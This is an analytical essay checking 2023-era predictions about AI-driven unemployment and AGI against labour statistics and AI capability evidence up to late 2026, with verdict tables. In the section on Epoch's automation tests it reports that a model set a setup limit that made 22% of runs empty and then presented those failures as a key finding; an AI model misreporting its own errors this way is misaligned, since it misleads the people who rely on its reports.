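A clearly worded test can still give the wrong answer. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls such a test misaligned, and distinguishes it from an ambiguous test, which people can reasonably read in several ways. The betting site Tradesports once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the department would not confirm the details, citing national security, so the site ruled that the event had not happened.

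His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100. The bet had a date and a price, but it was unclear what counted as "regularly" and whether a company's test kitchen was a restaurant. The two sides needed an arbiter, who was still unsure afterwards whether the ruling was correct.

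Forecasters disagree about whether to resolve a question by its exact wording or by its intended meaning. Metaculus favours the wording and compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. A forecaster who reads the text carefully should not lose because the author meant something else. Where the text gives no clear answer, Metaculus would rather annul the question than guess. For questions it considers especially important, it can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to decide. It also forbids authors to resolve their own questions.

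Gil reports that Polymarket, a prediction market, gave its own committee discretion over ambiguous cases. People who favour judging a question by its intent point out that, read literally, a question about one numbered gun bill would resolve No even if Congress passed the same measure as part of another bill. Opponents reply that discretion makes forecasters predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event, and that a corrupt arbiter could profit from it. A common compromise is to follow the wording unless it is unclear, and then go by the intent, but this works only if people agree on which wordings are clear.

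The argument for applying a test exactly as worded is weaker when the prediction comes from an interview. Users of a forecasting site accept a question's wording before they make a forecast. Goertzel never agreed to the test, which the assessor wrote three years later, so Goertzel's own words should take priority over it. If a test produces a result that the speaker plainly didn't mean, the assessor should discard that result. Metaculus's question about weak AGI could produce such a result, because it requires the AI to learn an Atari game.

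But an assessor can't use the spirit of a prediction to excuse a clear statement that turned out wrong. David Shapiro predicted AGI by September 2024. The assessor may ask what he meant by AGI, but not whether he really meant September 2024. It also helps if one person interprets the predictions and another grades them, for the same reason that Metaculus keeps authors from grading their own questions.

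Gil suggests asking about several proxies when no single question captures what matters. The three readings serve as such proxies for a statement already made.

### Goertzel's claim beside Guive Assadi's

After all four steps, Goertzel's remark becomes a forecast that there is about a 75% chance that by May 2028, AI short of AGI will be able to do enough of the work in about 80% of jobs that employers could manage without the people who hold them. The deadline has not passed, and there is still no agreed source for judging the result. Someone would have to test AI on the work of a fair sample of occupations, which no monthly statistic does.

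Goertzel's statement also doesn't predict unemployment. He called the change a benefit because people could "find better things to do" than work for a living, and such people wouldn't be counted in the unemployment rate. He did worry about the period when AI would be making one job after another obsolete, and said he didn't know how to solve the social problems, but he gave no date for that period.

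Guive Assadi's prediction, which jessicata recorded in 2025, needs far less work to make it testable. Assadi gave a less than 30% chance that US unemployment would be above 10% for any six-month span in the next five years, and said the aim of writing this down was to get the credit or blame. The prediction includes an event, a deadline and an upper limit on the probability, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics is the obvious source for the unemployment rate. The event is almost the strict reading of mass unemployment, except that it doesn't specify a cause.

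Even so, two other gaps remain. "Under 30%" could mean 29% or 1%, which would earn very different scores. Assadi also didn't say whether the rate must exceed 10% in each of the six months or only on average. But the assessor doesn't have to guess what Assadi was talking about, whereas most of the work on Goertzel's remark was guessing what it referred to.

### What a precise test leaves out

Some professional forecasters defended vague wording to Lehner and colleagues, saying that demands for clarity severely limit what they can express. "Backing down", for example, conveys that a government will accept something worse than it said it wanted, which a list of treaty terms might miss. Many also thought that percentages suggest false precision. Teigen (2022) concludes from a review of research, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, that both words and numbers convey information about the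 speakers' situation as well as the strength of an expectation. For example, a builder who says a delay is "possible" may be advising the customer to plan for one.

Kent had the same argument with colleagues he called the "poets", who wanted to keep phrases like "may well". He thought such phrases suggested odds without the writer having to state any. But he conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning anyway.

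The objection is right that a testable version loses some of the original meaning. The tested version of Goertzel's remark leaves out his optimism and his worry about the transition, which a reader might care about more than the 80%. That is a good reason to print the original words next to the test. But it isn't a reason to count a vague statement as accurate, because a statement that can mean so many things fits almost any outcome.

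Vague warnings can still be useful. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate. He hoped readers would then make contingency plans.

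## Checking the job claims against the labour market to November 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December. The threshold for mass unemployment is about 5.6% on the plain reading and 10% on the strict one. The rate hasn't reached either threshold since the 2023 predictions. It has been below 5% since September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

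The unemployment rate is 0.4 percentage points above its 2023 average. It reached 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and nearly 15% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. At a rate of 10% in November 2026, about 17 million Americans would have been out of work and looking for a job, compared with the actual 6.9 million.

### Could people have given up looking?

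The unemployment rate can stay low despite job losses if people have given up looking for work, and two measures that would reflect this have got worse.

| | 2023 average | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.6% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour-force participation rate | 62.6% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Employment-population ratio | 60.3% | 59.6% | 59.3% |

Between November 2025 and November 2026, unemployment fell by about 913,000 people, but employment also fell, by about 123,000. The unemployment rate fell only because the labour force shrank by about a million.

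If participation had stayed at 62.6% and all the extra people had looked for work without finding any, the labour force would be about 172.7 million. With 163.6 million employed, 9.0 million would be unemployed, a rate of 5.2%. That is still below 5.6%, even though it counts everyone who retired or went back to college as unemployed. An ageing population lowers participation every year with or without AI.

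The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts people outside the labour force who say they want a job. There were 5.5 million of them in November, 547,000 fewer than in October. Counting them all as unemployed would give an unemployment rate of 7.0%. Only 328,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

Unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, who do much of the office work that AI could in principle take over. But that figure leaves out most new graduates, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

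Hiring was still weak. Employers had added an average of only 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Hourly pay rose 3.0% while prices rose 3.7%. Rainey quotes the economist Heather Long, who called this "low hire, low fire". Such a market can be reasonably good for people who already have jobs, but it is hard for people looking for their first one.

### Layoffs that employers blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* that, by the firm's count, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI-attributed cuts totalled 142,393 for the first eleven months of 2026 and 214,218 since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

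Most of these cuts are recent. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which leaves about 17,000 for 2023 and 2024 together. Anyone who checked the predictions at the end of 2024 would therefore have found almost nothing in this series, which has since risen steeply.

The rise in AI-attributed cuts looks smaller when compared with total layoffs and employment. Employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*) and attributed about 21% of them to AI. The total was 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, although more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%. The AI-attributed cuts in 2026 equal about one job for every 1,150 employed Americans, and all those since 2023 equal about one for every 760. American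 employers also lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, mostly without a public announcement.

The monthly figures fluctuate because a few large companies can dominate them. In November the increase came largely from outside the technology industry. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons, the most for the sector since at least 2012, and insurers announced a record 5,711. Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such an announcement enters the count years before many of the workers leave, and some may never leave.

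Employers can exaggerate AI's part in a layoff. Automation may sound better to investors than weak sales or earlier overhiring, and nobody checks the stated reason. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that AI projects often fail because companies start by asking what can be automated instead of which problem needs solving. The magazine added that a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks a lot like cost cutting. On the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, Magrini said, "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data."

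Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Blaming it can anger staff and customers, and a company that stops hiring has no layoff to explain. IBM's policy of not replacing people who left could eliminate thousands of jobs without adding one to the Challenger count. The count could be too high or too low, so researchers have to look at employment itself to find out how many jobs AI has affected.

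### No sign of it in the overall mix of jobs

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University looked for disruption across the whole economy. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most exposed to it should be falling. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that they found little change in the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure during the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They also found no increase in the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs.

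The researchers also compared the period with the early years of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster this time, but this had begun before ChatGPT. They acknowledged that their method could miss a small disruption, though it would detect a widespread one. Their data ended in August 2025, before most of the layoffs that employers blamed on AI.

More recent payroll records lead to a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) draws on monthly records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

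### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The same records show a very different pattern for workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% from its November 2022 level in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

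The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Very little of it came from firing people, so a count of layoffs would not show it. After 2022, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did other young workers.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and judging by the growth figures, a little over half of them were in the exposed groups. So even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of all employment at these firms. A loss of that size could be a serious problem for people starting their careers and still have almost no effect on the national unemployment rate.

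Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as facts about employment and say they have not measured what AI caused. Several of their findings still point towards AI. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no similar decline in the second. The gap barely changed when the economists left out computing jobs, and was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. Rising interest rates don't explain it either. Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, but controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them left the estimate almost the same.

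Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. In the economists' main sample for this test, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points. It isn't clear which figure is better. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education also removes some of the effect of AI.

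A comparison starting in November 2022 also makes the timing look clearer than it is. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, but they had lost that advantage by the time ChatGPT came out. They then lost about another 17 points, which suggests the decline was more than a correction. Even so, Frank and colleagues, whose work the economists cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

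The most important doubt is whether ADP's customers resemble the rest of the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points at the ADP firms but only 2.2 points in the survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, however, the survey showed much faster growth in exposed jobs than in the others. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement. The 19% figure still probably overstates the national gap, though the problem in office-based industries looks real.

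*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September 2026, also found difficulties for people starting out. It reports that among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, but the two findings can both be right, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and becomes a shop assistant earns less even if neither job's pay has changed.

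*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from this group that layoffs were more common among exposed workers with college degrees. Insurance claims are a good way to find people who have lost jobs, but a graduate who never got a first job usually can't file one.

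### What Danish records add

Denmark allows a more direct test because researchers there can link people's AI use to their earnings. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys about chatbots to government employment records. They compared the change in earnings and hours among people who had adopted chatbots with the change among similar people who hadn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Adopters in Denmark already earned more before ChatGPT, and comparing changes prevents that older advantage from looking like an effect of AI.

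*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for workers or workplaces, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. It used surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and marketing, and records up to December 2024, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 summary of the paper.

The workers were using the technology. About 43% worked for employers that encouraged chatbots, and 6% for employers that banned them. But 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so saving time did not necessarily let employers cut jobs. AI also created new tasks for some users, such as checking its output or detecting homework that students had written with it.

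Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI were not driving the fall. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, the firms that adopted them should have cut back most. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, also reports no effect on early-career jobs.

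Findings from some other countries differ from Denmark's. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and Britain, starting in 2022. That timing counts against ChatGPT as the only cause, because it appeared at the very end of that year.

### Employment without AI

These results are more consistent than they first appear. The Yale researchers studied the whole workforce, so a problem confined to people under 26 would hardly show in their figures. The Danish records end in December 2024, by which time American employers had attributed only about 17,000 job cuts to AI. The ADP records run for another eighteen months, during which AI systems improved a great deal. Danish employers may also have responded differently from American ones.

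The methods can also produce different results for the same event. Suppose that every marketing firm in a city stops hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, but only half the firms have bought any AI. Comparing the two halves would show no effect, since both stopped hiring. Comparing marketing with nursing would show a large effect, but the result would also reflect anything else that had reduced hiring in marketing and not in nursing, such as a fall in advertising.

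Nobody can observe how many people would have had jobs if AI had never been invented, so every study needs a substitute for that figure, and AI can change the substitute too. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 young people would work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs without AI. AI leads employers to leave 50 of the exposed jobs unfilled, and the 50 people who would have had them work in restaurants instead. There are now 950 people in exposed jobs and 1,050 in other jobs. Measured against other jobs, employment in exposed jobs is 9.5% lower than if it had kept pace, although only 5% of the exposed jobs have gone and all 2,000 people are working.

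AI might also be creating jobs in the comparison group. Rainey attributes part of the growth in American manufacturing to AI investment, and most factory workers have low exposure to AI. New factory jobs would widen the employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations even if AI had removed no jobs from the exposed ones.

Economists still disagree about how much the evidence shows. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews a selection of recent studies, judges them inconclusive and calls claims about harm to particular groups premature. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say they can't yet be certain whether AI caused the gap. It seems more likely than not that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some office occupations, because the gap kept growing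 long after the pandemic distortions had ended and is concentrated where people hand work over to AI. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence, and the Danish result is a good reason not to be very confident about either.

### Verdicts

The first row of the table tests the general fear that many headlines encouraged, so a "false" there doesn't count against any particular forecaster. Andreessen's claim has no end date, so its verdict covers only the period up to November 2026.

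| Claim | Strict reading | Plain reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment by November 2026 | False | False | Probably true |
| Andreessen: AI won't cause unemployment | True so far | True so far | Probably false |
| Altman: jobs will "go away" | Too vague | Too vague | Probably true |
| Musk: a point when "no job is needed" | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague |
| LeCun: AI won't permanently destroy jobs | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague |
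| Krishna: AI creates more jobs than it eliminates | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague |
| Mostaque: India's outsourced coders up to level three "gone" by July 2025 | False | False | Unknown |
| World Economic Forum: net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Krishna: AI and automation replace 30% of certain IBM roles by May 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
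| Goertzel: AI could make about 80% of jobs obsolete, by May 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Mostaque: no (traditional) programmers by July 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| BT: 40,000 to 55,000 fewer workers by March 2030 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Both readings of the mass unemployment claim are scored "false" because they require a rise in unemployment that hasn't happened. Since there is no such rise to explain, these verdicts don't depend on any of the disputed studies. The studies do matter for the lenient reading, that some occupations have had measurable job losses, which is scored "probably true" mainly on the evidence about young American workers.

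Andreessen scores well on the plain reading, which is the one that counts. Judging him on the lenient reading alone would be unfair, because his essay was about unemployment across the whole economy. However, the record so far only weakly supports his reasoning. He argued that regulation would protect employment even if AI became very capable, but unemployment could have stayed low because most employers were slow to use AI or because the labour force was shrinking.

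Altman gave no number or date, so only the lenient reading of his remark can be tested. Testing Krishna's claim about job creation would require counting the jobs that AI creates, including the factory jobs that depend on AI investment, and deciding which of them would have existed anyway.

Mostaque's claim about India is the only one in the table with a specific occupation and a deadline that has passed. Taken literally, it failed, because Indian outsourcing companies still employed many junior programmers in July 2025. It also failed on the plain reading that most of them would lose their jobs. On a lenient reading, AI would only need to have measurably reduced the number of these jobs, and checking that would require Indian payroll records like ADP's.

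American figures from 2026 shouldn't count for or against the predictions that are not yet due. The World Economic Forum's prediction covers many countries, and the claims about IBM and BT concern individual companies, which could shrink a great deal without noticeably changing any national statistic.

The table omits Goldman Sachs and *GPTs are GPTs* because their best-known figures measured exposure to AI and did not forecast job losses, so neither low unemployment nor layoffs can show whether they were right. Goldman also gave an illustration in which AI replaces 7% of American jobs, but it set no date, and its economists expected most of those workers to find other jobs, so the unemployment rate would be a poor test of it.

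## Checking the AGI and singularity claims against AI at the end of 2026

Employment figures can't show whether AGI has arrived, because employers might take years to start using a very capable machine. The claim has to be checked against what AI systems can do, and by late 2026 their abilities were very uneven. The best systems were helping to solve mathematics problems that had gone unsolved for years, yet they still made research mistakes that a careful junior employee would have caught.

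### What AI could do by late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Less than two years earlier, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

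AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, had also become much better at long software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In February 2026 that length was 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record of 6.6 hours, as akimakimov (2026) noted in *AGI Progress Journal*. Agents could finish some tasks that would take a person nearly two working days, but they failed at about half of them.

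AI was speeding up AI research too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

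The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one speeds up work compared with using no AI. Writing scripts is also only part of a research project. If that part took up a fifth of the project and AI made it 1.8 times as fast, the whole project would finish only about 9% sooner.

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested two models on a harder task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and Owen concluded that AI could not yet automate AI R&D.

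### 65% of the requirements and none of the tasks

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded each result against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Epoch could hand a task over to a model only if the model scored 100%.

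The best models in October averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an employer would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The AI systems did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgement.

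*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model met the standard on any task.

"None" slightly understates what AI could do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test excluded work AI had already taken over. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a professional standard, though lower than Epoch's own.

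A model can meet most requirements and still fail every task because one bad mistake can spoil a piece of work. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet 95% of them on average but will meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

### Is it AGI yet?

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange). OpenAI's Greg Brockman also said AGI was here, according to Latent Space, an AI newsletter. Its writers did not feel qualified to judge that, but after using Astra heavily, they considered it a fully capable AI engineer.

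Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was more specific in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it did expert work in many fields but fell well behind people in parts of the same tasks.

In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and dull, with fifteen weeks of lessons and tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. It could fix each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it didn't identify any of them itself.

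This unevenness is why the three readings of AGI give different answers. The lenient reading requires an hour's educated conversation and good results on written tests. The best models of late 2026 meet it, since they beat most educated people on almost any exam. The plain reading requires competence at roughly all kinds of cognitive work, so an excellent score in mathematics can't make up for failure elsewhere. The models still fail at planning research and noticing when their own work is poor. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's check on earlier predictions, adds that AI was still far from organising a typical wedding for 100 guests on its own.

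The claim therefore fails on the plain reading, but only narrowly. Epoch's standard may be higher than an ordinary employer's, and Fable 5.2 reached 82% only weeks after the best models had averaged 65%. The claim fails more clearly on the strict reading, which requires AI to do over 95% of intellectual work better and more cheaply than people.

### The claims whose deadlines have passed

David Shapiro predicted AGI by September 2024. A few months after that date, the best AI system could do 24.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer work such as adding page numbers to a document. A system that fails three-quarters of those tasks can't do roughly all cognitive work, so his prediction was false on the strict and plain readings. It was partly true on the lenient reading, because GPT-4 had matched educated people on many written exams by then. However, there was no good evidence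 that it could pass for an educated person in an hour-long conversation. Shapiro later predicted superintelligence "by 2026 or 2027", which needs its own entry.

Dario Amodei's prediction did better. His threshold was the hour's conversation alone, and by August 2026 a model had probably met it, at least in ordinary conversation. A suspicious expert trying to expose the machine might still succeed. Amodei had also said that such a model might not transform the economy, which fits the employment record so far.

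Siqi Chen predicted that by November 2026 people would either be dead or have "a god as a servant." Most people were alive that month, and a chatbot that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery isn't a god. On a lenient reading, "god" could mean a machine that is far better than any person at something. That reading is too vague to be worth scoring, because chess programs had met that standard long before 2023 and the prediction would already have been true when he made it.

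Elon Musk's statement is harder to judge because it has several parts. Only the three achievements he said were less than three years away can be tested.

**A novel as good as J. K. Rowling's.** No AI-written novel has won anything like Rowling's readership. Mollick's experience with the Auden course suggests this is because the author of a long book needs to notice when it has become boring. It would take a blind test to find out whether an AI novel would do well if readers didn't know who wrote it.

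**New physics.** If a new calculation in theoretical physics counts as a discovery, this part has probably come true, because such work is close to the mathematics that AI already does well. Musk's wording suggests a bigger discovery. In 2025 Demis Hassabis thought AI that could come up with something like relativity was probably three to five years away, and OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, recorded both remarks.

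**New technology.** GPT-5.6 Sol devised a training method that was new and worked a little, so the method counts as an invention on the lenient reading. But it had only 15% of the benefit of an existing method, so few people would adopt it. This was a single test, and it doesn't rule out that AI has invented something better elsewhere.

Since one success might be enough, Musk's prediction is probably true on the lenient reading and unsettled on the plain one. It is false on the strict reading, which requires all three at the level of the best people. The version in some headlines, that AI would be smarter than the smartest human at anything, is also false, but Musk had hedged that part.

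In 2024 he said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, a prediction Taylor marked mostly false. He later dropped the hedge and predicted digital superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure". That deadline is less than four weeks away.

None of these people gave a date for a singularity, so the last row of the table tests the general expectation. METR's pilot satisfies the lenient reading, that AI measurably speeds up the development of better AI. The plain reading, that AI is driving technology forward ten times faster, fails because AI can't yet match a recent training method designed by humans. The strict reading includes the plain one, so it fails too.

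| Claim | Strict reading | Plain reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by December 2026 | False | False | True |
| Shapiro: AGI by September 2024 | False | False | Partly true |
| Amodei: could seem like a well-educated person by August 2026 | Unknown | Probably true | True |
| Chen: dead, or served by a god, by November 2026 | False | False | Too vague |
| Musk: novel as good as Rowling's by November 2026 | False | False | Unknown |
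| Musk: new physics by November 2026 | False | Unknown | Probably true |
| Musk: new technology by November 2026 | False | Unknown | Probably true |
| A singularity by December 2026 | False | False | True |

### The "weak AGI" question is still open

In July 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that a "weakly general" AI would appear by January 2026. In July 2026 the question was still open. Metaculus's median forecast was then 3 September 2027, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median date was about 20 months later than it had been three years earlier, although the time left until that date had fallen from about 30 months to 14.

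This may seem odd, since AI can do university-level mathematics and the question asks only for things a college-educated person finds easy. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Mollick relayed a view that AI had met three of the four criteria. The table compares those three claims with what the question requires.

| Requirement | Model credited | What is still missing |
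|---|---|---|
| Turing test of the Loebner Silver kind | GPT-4.5 | A test under comparable rules |
| 90% on a robust Winograd test | GPT-3 | The same result from the system that does the rest |
| 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | Evidence that it trained on fewer than ten SAT exams |
| All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours | None | A demonstration |
| One unified system for everything | None | A single model that does all four |

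The three credits came from three different models, and the question doesn't allow combining results across models. A newer model could surely pass both the Winograd and SAT tests, though the SAT exams in its training data would still be a problem.

The Atari game is the clearest gap. In a comment under *2023 in AI predictions*, Taylor was unimpressed by AI's results on it because the programs tried random actions until something worked and then remembered the answer, which takes a lot of practice. AI has become much better at games since then. Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of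 unfamiliar puzzle games.

So the question may be open mainly because nobody has tried to build a system that passes all four tests. AI companies have little to gain from building a chatbot that hides what it is, or from training one on a game from 1984. The resolution rules, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, also accept a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. Brockman's remark that AGI is here doesn't address the four tests. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

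The rules also date the event to the first public description of a system that people later judge to qualify, so the official date could be earlier than the announcement that settles the question.

### Steinhardt's mathematics contest

Nobody has held the theorem-proving contest that Jacob Steinhardt gave GPT-2030 a 50% chance of winning, but AI would probably win it already, more than three years early. The median professor would be at a disadvantage, working outside their own speciality. FrontierMath is weaker evidence than the open problems because it checks only final answers, and the contest requires proofs. A fair contest would need theorems too new to be in the AI's training data.

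He also expected superhuman hacking and coding. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so he may turn out to have been early on hacking as well. The evidence on coding is less clear. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but only 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Neither index shows whether a model is better than the best programmers.

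The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 were much further off. They expected it to take more than 25 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, but AI was helping to solve such problems within three years.

### How the cautious forecasts did

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records but usually no special knowledge of the subject. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

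| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

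The four results weren't independent. One mistaken belief, that progress would be slower, could produce all four errors, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

The same people expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual was less accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, but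 it is the wrong rule for predicting AI scores.

AI researchers made a similar mistake in a survey in the summer of 2022. A year later, Asterisk found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later. Five of them came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. A 2016 panel's forecasts had been too early about as often as too late.

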